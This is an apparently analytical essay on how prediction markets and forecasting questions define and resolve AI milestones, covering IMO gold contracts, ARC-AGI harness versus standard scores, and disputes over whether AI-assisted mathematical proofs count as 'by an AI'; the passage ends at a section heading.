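Kalshi's traders could easily have misunderstood what they were buying. The public page, Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, summarised the condition as an AI winning the gold medal. The contract terms in Kalshi's *IMOAI* are much narrower. The contract pays out only if someone has won the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), according to the organisers.

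The Grand Challenge had been inactive since at least November 2024, so in practice the outcome depended on AIMO alone. XTX Markets, a trading firm, created AIMO in 2023 with a $10 million fund to encourage open AI models that can reason mathematically. Half of the money is for a grand prize, which the Oxford Mathematical Institute said would go to the first "publicly-shared" model capable of an IMO gold medal. OpenAI and DeepMind had kept their models private, so those models were ineligible however well they scored.

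The rest of the fund pays for progress prizes, which have asked for whole-number answers rather than the proofs required at the olympiad. In the second round, which ended in 2025, entrants had five hours on four modest GPUs to answer 50 problems, or six minutes each. One Manifold trader judged the problems a level easier than the IMO's. A team from Nvidia won with 34 correct answers, up from the first winner's 29 in 2024. These results show how well an open model can do with limited time and hardware, but not whether one could write five olympiad proofs with more time.

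In the spring of 2025, a trader noticed that real-money markets put the chance of gold at about 30%, while Manifold had about 70%. Another replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If both prices were right, the chance that somebody would win one of the two prizes, given that an AI reached gold at all, was

0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

That looks high for a condition that required a company to publish its best mathematical model, or an independent team to match it, within months, and some of Kalshi's buyers probably hadn't read the contract.

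*Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* reported that real-money markets tend to be more accurate than Manifold on the same question. That rule didn't apply here, because the two questions looked the same but were different. Anyone who applied it would have preferred the real-money market's 30% and underestimated the chance of a gold-level score.

Polymarket's wording was less clear than Kalshi's contract. Its 2025 market was to resolve "yes" if any AI got a gold medal at the IMO. The rules then named the Grand Challenge and AIMO as resolution sources, and added that the market would resolve "yes" if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Holders of "yes" shares could argue that this was only one way to reach "yes", and that the IMO president's public confirmation of DeepMind's gold-medal score was enough. Holders of "no" shares could reply that neither named source had confirmed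 anything. A stricter argument for "no" was that only students can receive medals.

Polymarket has a procedure for disputes of this kind:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which they lose if the proposal turns out to be wrong.
2. If nobody challenges the proposal within a short period, it stands and the market pays out.
3. A challenger also has to put up a bond. The first challenge cancels the proposal, and someone makes a new one.
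4. A second challenge sends the question to holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. They vote in secret, then reveal their votes, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and the others lose a little.

Voters are rewarded for siding with the majority, which is meant to make them vote honestly. But a voter who thinks "yes" is the better reading and expects most others to choose "no" earns more by voting "no". Critics add that a few people hold a large share of the tokens, and that buying control of a vote could cost less than the sum at stake in a large market. *Forecasting newsletter for August 2024* (2024) gives the example of Venezuela's presidential election, where the first resolution favoured Nicolás Maduro but the market resolved for his opponent after a dispute. The newsletter suggests that traders in ambiguous markets bet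 on their ability to influence the vote as much as on the event.

Traders exchanged about $1 million in the 2025 olympiad market. In the last trades, a "no" share cost 99.9 cents and would pay $1 if "no" won. Traders evidently expected the narrow reading to prevail, and the market almost certainly settled that way. They didn't change their minds in November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and reported that it had solved five of the six problems. AIMO had been set up to encourage something close to this, but the market required somebody to win the prize, and a company's own report about its model doesn't meet that requirement.

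### A public model in a new harness

The third Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), asked whether the public would be able to produce gold-level solutions with an AI that outsiders could run before the contest. Even early access for a few outside safety testers would count, but an internal tool like AlphaProof would not. The creator, Lovre, wanted to limit how much information about the problems could reach the AI, and regarded requiring public access before the contest as a simple way to do it.

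Lovre had planned to copy the outcome of the market on the bet where possible, but that didn't help because the winning models in that market were private. The answer instead depended on what people could do with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two groups got very different results.

The first was MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests language models on new mathematics contests. For each answer, a model wrote 32 drafts and compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair, and human judges graded the last one left. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 13 of the 42 points, but bronze required 19. xAI's Grok 4 scored five points (11.9%).

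*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, describes a harness that solved five problems with the same Gemini model. They first reported the harness within days of the contest.

1. The model writes a complete solution. The prompt stresses rigour and tells it not to disguise gaps.
2. It rereads the draft and improves it. Each reply has a maximum length, so this also gives the model a second allowance for thinking.
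3. A different prompt turns the same model into an examiner, which lists errors and unjustified steps.
4. The model revises the proof in response, and the examiner checks it again.
5. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row, and gives up after ten failures in a row.

Repeated checking is useful even when each check is unreliable. Suppose the examiner misses the flaw in a bad proof 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance of missing it five times running is

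0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

An examiner that wrongly faults a good proof 10% of the time would pass it five times in a row in only 59% of cases. The rest go back for unnecessary revision, which takes more computing but needn't spoil the proof. The assumption that the checks are independent is weak, since one model checking its own work may make the same mistake every time.

Like Huang and Yang, MathArena had the model generate a lot of text and judge it, so its test was not of the bare model. But MathArena left its drafts as they were, while Huang and Yang's program repaired its own. If a model almost never writes a complete proof in one go, choosing the best of 32 incomplete ones won't earn full marks.

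Lovre resolved the market "no" on July 29, citing MathArena. A trader brought up Huang and Yang's work and suggested waiting, because other people might find clever prompts for older models. Lovre replied that the two researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one solution 20 times. A footnote disclosed the hints, which suggested induction for Problem 1 and coordinate geometry for Problem 2. Though short, they point the model to an approach, and Tao had listed that kind of help among the changes that make the contest easier.

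Lovre's broader objection was that anyone writing prompts after the contest could look up the solutions. At the extreme, they could paste a solution into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Subtler hints are hard to detect, and even the person writing the prompt may not notice them.

Early responses to this were mixed. Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) includes a reply, apparently from the researchers, that calls the prompts very general and promises an automatic version. The reply also concedes that someone without mathematical training would find it hard to get the same score, which suggests that the researchers' own skill mattered. Another commenter complained that the researchers had explained the steps only in outline.

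The later version of the paper is a better answer because Huang and Yang ran the pipeline with three models, and it solved five problems with each.

| Model | Score when choosing the best of 32 drafts | Problems solved with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

This makes it unlikely that the prompts worked only because the researchers had fitted them to Gemini, but they could still have fitted them to these six problems. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence than the other two because OpenAI released the model in August, after the solutions were public. Huang and Yang's claim to have avoided contamination covers only models released before the contest.

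On the wording alone, the later version makes a decent case for "yes", because two people outside Google used a public model to produce five proofs and the rules didn't require the harness to predate the problems. Lovre's "no" is easier to defend based on the market's stated purpose, especially given the hints in the first version. But Lovre decided only about two weeks after the contest, before the better evidence existed.

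Traders had the same argument in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, where "yes" stood at 5%. Gemini was public before the contest but the harness, the program that runs it, was not, so the answer depends on whether "AI model" includes the harness. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the answer, thought the harness should disqualify the result unless its creators had announced it before the contest.

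Lovre proposed a fair test. If the exact same prompting strategy and 2025 models achieved gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems, Lovre would admit the error and pay every "yes" bettor twice what they would have won. Nobody could have written those prompts with the 2026 solutions in mind, so the test removes the main worry. The problems have been available since July 2026, but no such run is known.

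### Perfect scores and a falling price in 2026

The 2026 olympiad, in Shanghai, left much less room for dispute. Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both scored 42 out of 42. According to the automatic summary on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, official IMO graders verified the scores under a formal protocol that allowed no human intervention after the problems were released. Models by OpenAI, Anthropic and others also scored 42 out of 42 in tests that analysts ran themselves.

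In 2025, the IMO confirmed DeepMind's proofs but not the conditions under which the system produced them. A rule against intervention addresses that gap. Perfect scores also make the medal cutoff irrelevant.

On Polymarket, however, the implied chance of an AI winning gold fell from about 82% in June, before the contest, to 15% in August, after two perfect scores. The company had opened its 2026 market in November 2025 with the same wording and two sources, changing only the dates.

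The most likely explanation is that many early buyers had read only the market's title. They were right about the contest, but then learned that the market depended on a dormant challenge and a prize nobody had won. Some may instead have expected an open model to win the AIMO prize and then lost hope. Trading totaled only about $10,000 by August, so a few people could have moved the price.

Automated commentary can make this kind of misunderstanding worse. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page that tracks Polymarket prices, recorded a half-point rise to 73 cents and suggested that traders might be "reading new information" from the Grand Challenge's website, although the committee behind that website had been inactive for well over a year.

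The market closes on December 31. It can still resolve "yes" if AIMO awards its grand prize by then, or if a disputed proposal reaches the token holders and they prefer the broader reading. Polymarket would have avoided the problem by using a source that somebody still maintained. The IMO itself was a good candidate by August 2025 at the latest.

### Which forecasters were right

The choice of criteria also affects how people score old forecasts. In July 2021 the median forecast for an AI winning IMO gold was 2043. According to a list quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it moved to 2029 a year later, then to 2028, and to 2026 by July 2024. Anyone who counts the 2025 results as gold will conclude that forecasters were too cautious throughout, though much less so by 2024.

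Under the terms of the bet, Yudkowsky gained his one bit of credit. Christiano did better on the second forecast, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under Christiano's formula, and none of the four companies solved it. He had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would move his views on AI in the same direction as a full success, but less far.

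The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI winning IMO gold in a large 2022 tournament. When it scored the answers in 2025, it counted the July results as a success. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions, had given gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, so lower is better. With the outcome coded as "yes", the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, which are both bad scores, though the experts' is slightly better. Under Polymarket's criteria, the outcome would have been coded as "no", and the scores would have been about 0.001 and 0.007, which are both excellent and put the superforecasters ahead.

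## Test setups in the ARC Prize, 2025 and 2026

Manifold's traders had argued over whether a harness written after the olympiad could count as part of a model released before it. The ARC Prize organisers had to answer a similar question for their whole leaderboard. They first gave harnesses their own category, then kept them off the official leaderboard, and by September 2026 were publishing two scores for the same model.

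### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

In 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. These take a person about five minutes each on average, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles, according to the organisers' technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). NVARC's winning program in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize limited each entry's spending to $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 per puzzle.

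Commercial models ran outside the contest, where higher costs were allowed. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best of them, with 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Outsiders got higher scores by putting such models inside a harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle by itself, and 54% at $31 a puzzle, about 38 times the cost, in a harness built by the company Poetiq. Poetiq reported a similar score with Opus 4.5 at about $60 a puzzle.

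ARC Prize calls this kind of harness a refinement loop. A typical one works like this:

1. The model proposes several programs, or sets of written instructions, that might turn the first grid of each example pair into the second.
2. The harness tries each candidate on the example pairs, where it already has the right answers.
3. It tells the model where the results were wrong.
4. The model revises its candidates, and the cycle repeats until one of them reproduces every example. The harness then applies that candidate to the test grid.

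The examples are an imperfect check, because a program can reproduce all three and still use the wrong rule. The model repairs its drafts instead of only choosing among them, as in Huang and Yang's olympiad harness.

ARC Prize created a category called "Model Refinements" for these entries and verified Poetiq's open-source entry. At $31 a puzzle, a run of 120 puzzles cost about $3,700, within the organisers' $10,000 limit. The organisers said all the harnesses they had seen were specific to one kind of task. They expected general versions to end up behind the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software uses a model.

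### Games scored by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game is turn-based and has several levels. ARC Prize released 25 of the games to the public, uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for the contest.

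A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. Ten people try each game for the first time, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. The score for the level is the square of the human number divided by the AI's number. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets

(10/20)² = 25%.

Later levels count for more, and a system gets only a little credit for beating the baseline. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking and running code do not. A system can therefore simulate a thousand moves in its own software, make the best one and be charged with a single action, which helps explain why harnesses that let a model write code do so well.

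The formula changed within weeks. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players, which is harder to match than the median. Claude Opus 4.6's published score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, moving it past Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%) and GPT 5.4, which fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline can't lower a score, so ARC Prize presumably also reran some of the tests. Anyone who had bet on which company led at launch would have needed to know which version of the scores counted.

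To save money, the organisers stop a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. They call the effect on scores negligible, because a system that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. But players must finish the levels in order, so a system that is stopped early also loses the later ones. For example, a game might have five levels that count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A system that needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 and matches people on the other levels would score 87% without the cap but under 7% with it, because its run would end on level 2. Few systems probably behave like this, but the benchmark is meant to find systems that explore for a long time and then suddenly understand the game.

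The spending limit has been much looser in practice. In June, testing Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $10,000, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* promised a firm maximum per game. Three months later, the organisers published 12 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. In November, their testing policy still limited each run to $10,000. A forecaster who had relied on that limit to exclude expensive results would have been wrong.

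### One prompt for every model

For the official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It supplied no tools and allowed no custom harness. The organisers wanted to measure a system that nobody had prepared for these games, like a person on a first visit to the testing centre.

The ARC Prize organisers were worried about two kinds of preparation. Developers can prepare a system for particular games, and to show how easy this is, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. They can also prepare it for this type of game in general, by training it on imitations or writing useful strategies into a harness. The organisers said they would discount both as far as possible. Anyone may post harness results on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report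 their own scores. The organisers warn against treating these scores as progress towards AGI.

Their main evidence came from researchers at Duke University, who had built a harness around three public games before they could see the others. The harness let the model search the record of its past moves with Python code instead of rereading thousands of coloured cells. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the rest of the public games. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

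The organisers concluded that models could read the grids and send valid moves well enough, since one had scored almost perfectly on TR87 under the same conditions. This seems right. They also concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but the two results don't support this very well. The Decoder described TR87 as a known game, but it isn't one of the three that the harness targeted. On that basis, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, so its success carried over unevenly.

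The rule also had a gap, which the organisers acknowledged. They can withhold tools from a model, but they can't see what runs behind a company's API. If a company moves a harness to its own servers, the leaderboard treats the harness and model together as the model, so software that once counted as outside help can later count as part of the model. ARC Prize expects good ideas to move behind the API in this way. For example, outside researchers first prompted models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built such reasoning into o1.

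### Two settings that tripled a score

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed very low for months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and later that month ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2%.

OpenAI's staff thought a score of 7.8% was suspiciously low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to how the official software handled the model's memory.

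- After every move, the software threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
- When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest messages. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 of them. One level of a public game takes people about 50 actions, which means that the model could forget how a level began before finishing it.

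OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarized the model's earlier conversation instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent.

Headlines compared OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure came from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. It is unclear which company this difference favors, because ARC Prize's technical report calls the public games easier, while its current policy calls them harder.

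François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but did not object to general settings available to any customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that different settings for different companies might make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

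### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize applied this distinction when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports separate results for two setups. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's API also preserves the model's private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. In both setups, ARC Prize tells the model nothing about the games and doesn't supply code execution or web search.

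Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, for $26,098, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, for $18,817. The adapter runs cost less because the model repeated less work. On the games Astra solved in both setups, they used 49% less text and were about 3.7 times as fast. Memory mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

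OpenAI announced the 99.9% score at launch in *GPT-6 Astra*, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, so most of the improvement came from the new model. The adapter settings alone had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, though that was on the public games.

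By December there were pairs of scores for several models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7%, probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November, in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". The news site Paktechstan gave 81.2% in its December account of ARC Prize's annual results, perhaps from a later run. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and no mention of the harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the table's figures for the other three models match their adapter scores.

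Which company leads on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup. Anthropic's model leads by about ten points in the Standard harness, while OpenAI's leads by about two in the adapter. A forecasting question on which company would have the best ARC-AGI-3 score in November could therefore resolve either way. Someone who used the results table would choose OpenAI, probably without noticing that Anthropic was also a possible answer.

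The table is also a poor guide to how fast models improved. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, less than two months apart, but the first score is from the Standard harness and the second from the adapter. A question on when a model would pass 90% would have resolved in September if adapter scores counted, but would still be open if only standard scores did.

### Part of the product, or human insight

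OpenAI argues that no test measures a model in isolation, because someone must always choose the settings. If so, it makes sense to use the settings customers use. The comparison with people also supports this choice, because ARC Prize's human testers didn't forget their reasoning after each move, and the organisers say they try to give people and machines the same procedure. If a test erases a model's reasoning after every turn, the score partly depends on how well the model takes notes.

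The organisers reply that the Standard harness gives the model everything it needs, as long as the model selects what to write down. They believe a future AGI should be able to work under those conditions, and a shared interface lets them compare companies directly. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while customers are buying a model. This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as TNW notes, any developer can switch on the same features.

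The case against a tailored harness is much stronger. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema. It makes a model identify the objects on the grid, write the game's rules as a program, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. These are good instructions for anyone facing an unknown game, but people wrote them, so a model that follows them has shown less than one that thinks of the same approach unprompted.

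Schema's score also depends on selective reruns. Its makers first ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8, reran any game that scored below 80% with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. This is best-of-*n* selection for the low-scoring games, whereas ARC Prize counts a single run. A person might reasonably use the same fallback at work, but only if the system could detect that its first attempt had gone badly. Here, the makers used the benchmark's own scores to identify those attempts.

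Some harnesses fall between these cases. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Claude Opus 5 in a general-purpose, open-source kit for building agents, and compares the result with the model's official 30.16%. If the kit contained nothing specific to these games, it would meet Chollet's condition that nobody developed it for the benchmark. But it isn't a setting in Anthropic's API, so the score doesn't belong under either of ARC Prize's two official setups.

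Human preparation can still affect a score when harnesses are banned, because developers can put it into the training instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though the test couldn't show what Anthropic had trained the model on. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

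The evidence of such familiarity is clearer for ARC-AGI-2. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning included "Green (3)", which matches the benchmark's own numbering of colours. The prompt had included neither that numbering nor the benchmark's name.

For a forecasting question, the adapter is probably the better default, because most people who ask what AI can do mean products customers can use. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models. Results from a tailored harness are harder to use, and a question that allows them should at least require semi-private games and one run per game.

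### What "grand prize" meant in March and in December

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% was ineligible for the prize money, as o3's score had been in 2024, because the Kaggle contest still bans internet access. The contest allows tailored systems, and entrants may put as much human insight into a program as they like, provided that they publish it.

In 2024 and 2025, the grand prize was for reaching 85%. For 2026, the organisers wanted to pay it out whatever happened, because it was the last year for ARC-AGI-2. They described the 2026 terms in two quite different ways.

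| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | to the top score | $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution |
| First prize for accuracy | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Bonus for reaching 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $700,000 |

In March, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* tied the grand prize to accuracy. By June, ARC Prize was instead awarding it for a written account of a solution, which judges would score from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria. The 85% accuracy target now applied only to the bonus. A team with a mediocre score and an excellent explanation could win the grand prize, so a question that asked only whether the organisers had awarded it could have resolved "yes" without anyone coming near 85%. The Manifold author who had promised to keep the 85% bar had foreseen this problem.

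Four teams passed 85% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from NVARC's 24% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI grand prize. Offline programs had nearly caught up with commercial products, since GPT-6.2's best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 95.8%.

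Both versions of the prize page promised the bonus to the first eligible solution above 85%, but the four teams shared it, which the organisers' sole discretion over awards allows. The bonus was $150,000, which suggests that the June terms applied. Under those terms, Chen's first prize and an equal share of the bonus would come to $112,500. Chen reportedly won about $450,000, so most of that was probably for written work rather than accuracy. Paktechstan nevertheless described 85% as the score that unlocked the grand prize, as it had been in earlier years.

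ARC-AGI-3 has its own grand prize of $700,000, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, so the grand prize remains unclaimed. A year earlier, the same team won a preview contest on other games with 12.58%. Its 2026 score is slightly higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness, but Tufa Labs could design its entry for these games, while GPT-6.2 Astra had to play them with a generic prompt.

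Adding components around a model didn't always help the entrants. In July, ARC Prize described the three winners of an interim prize for teams that published their work early. One winner had built a harness around an open OpenAI model, and its best run came with all the extra components turned off.

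## Proofs by AI or with AI: questions about open problems in 2026

ARC Prize runs its own test, so it can withhold advice from a model, but nobody supervises a mathematician who spends months on an unsolved problem with a language model. The mathematician usually chooses the problem, writes the prompts, decides which drafts to pursue, checks the result and writes it up. Any of these steps may take more skill than the calculations done between them, so once AI began to solve open problems, people disagreed about whether a proof was "by an AI" or only "with" one.

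*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a general template in which AI tools will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, "with some level of human supervision", at some expense and with some success rate. Anyone writing a forecasting question has to replace each "some" with a definite condition. Many question writers define the task and the date carefully but describe the supervision with a single word, such as "autonomously".

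### Ten questions and a request for transcripts

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research as a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026) reports that the group was frustrated that AI companies claimed mathematical results without showing how they got them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question's author already had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online. The group posted the proofs in encrypted form and gave everyone about a week to try the questions before revealing the proofs.

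The organisers wanted to know what AI could do "without an expert in the loop", but they put few conditions on entrants. Systems could search the internet, and there was no grading scheme. Participants would "ideally" share a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI. In their own trials, the organisers gave each system one try at a question and did not respond to its answer. The best public models struggled with many of the questions, and the organisers expected that they could have got better answers by interacting with the models.

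*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI called the human supervision limited, but that its researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning. The model also exchanged drafts with ChatGPT for checking and formatting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first thought six answers had a high chance of being correct. After feedback from experts, the company put the number at five or more and accepted that one answer it had been confident about was wrong.

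Google DeepMind used Aletheia, an agent that is built on its Gemini Deep Think model and writes, verifies and revises its own proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's answers, compared with about five correct answers from OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Aletheia was better, because the organisers graded neither entry and OpenAI's staff did some of the prompting by hand.

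The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls OpenAI's prompting "rule-breaking", which seems too harsh. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) confirms that the organisers had not enforced any rules on how people worked on the questions. But the prompting did make the result less useful to the organisers, who wanted to measure what AI could do without an expert's help.

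For the second batch, in June, the organisers tested and graded the systems themselves. They accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams, all of which called publicly available models. Such testing largely removes the need to trust an entrant's account of who did what. It works only for problems that somebody has already solved in private, so nobody could use it for a famous open problem.

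### New proofs, joint proofs and old papers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them still open, which makes them a convenient test for AI. When someone announces that an AI has "solved" one, the AI may have found a new proof alone, helped a person find one, or located an old paper that already contained the answer. Scientific American describes the Erdős problems as a showcase for AI's growing strength as a mathematical search engine. Finding an old paper is useful, but a forecaster who asked whether AI could prove new theorems would want to exclude it. The distinction may take time to settle, because someone may later discover that an apparently new proof had already been published.

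Aletheia autonomously solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700 problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. This result would resolve a question about whether an AI could solve at least one open Erdős problem as yes, but a question about a particular problem chosen in advance would probably resolve no.

Descriptions of later results varied even when the same people were involved. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* credits Alpöge with finding it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) described mathematicians as "relegated to the role of shepherd" while AI closed the questions. In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, "assisted by Claude", announced Hadamard matrices (grids of 1s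 and −1s with a special symmetry) of twelve sizes for which none were known.

The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI released a solution in September. Willison describes a rival effort by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked for almost a year with both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. A question that required "an AI" to find their proof would have to account for the work of two mathematicians and two companies' models.

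### What Alpöge and Claude each did

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that implies a precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

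Alpöge directed the work, and his letter is the main evidence of how they divided it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it at length. It describes roughly this sequence:

1. Alpöge was pursuing a combination of two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simpler "toy setting". One of them was itself new.
2. He guided the work to a situation in the real problem that resembled the toy one.
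3. Claude then "far outpaced" him, with tens of contributions that amazed him. In one, it had to choose the length of a chain of theta lifts, a construction from number theory. For a sum over *X* numbers, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum over a million numbers would need a thousand links.
4. The two of them translated the argument into Lean.

The letter's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary prose. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

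People had a smaller part in a result on the same subject that Anthropic published in August, and apparently did not supply the main idea. Claude found a partial result as a by-product of a staff member's request about the Riemann hypothesis. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work, and another employee and Claude produced the Lean version.

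In November, Alpöge contributed ideas, but their share of the work is hard to measure. Suppose a problem has 1,000 plausible approaches, and an AI needs a day to explore each. A mathematician who rules out all but ten saves 990 days of work, even without writing any of the proof. But if the AI could have ruled out the same approaches in an hour, the advice saved only that hour. Rerunning the experiment with a model that has read the proof would not be a fair test.

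### How question writers defined "by an AI"

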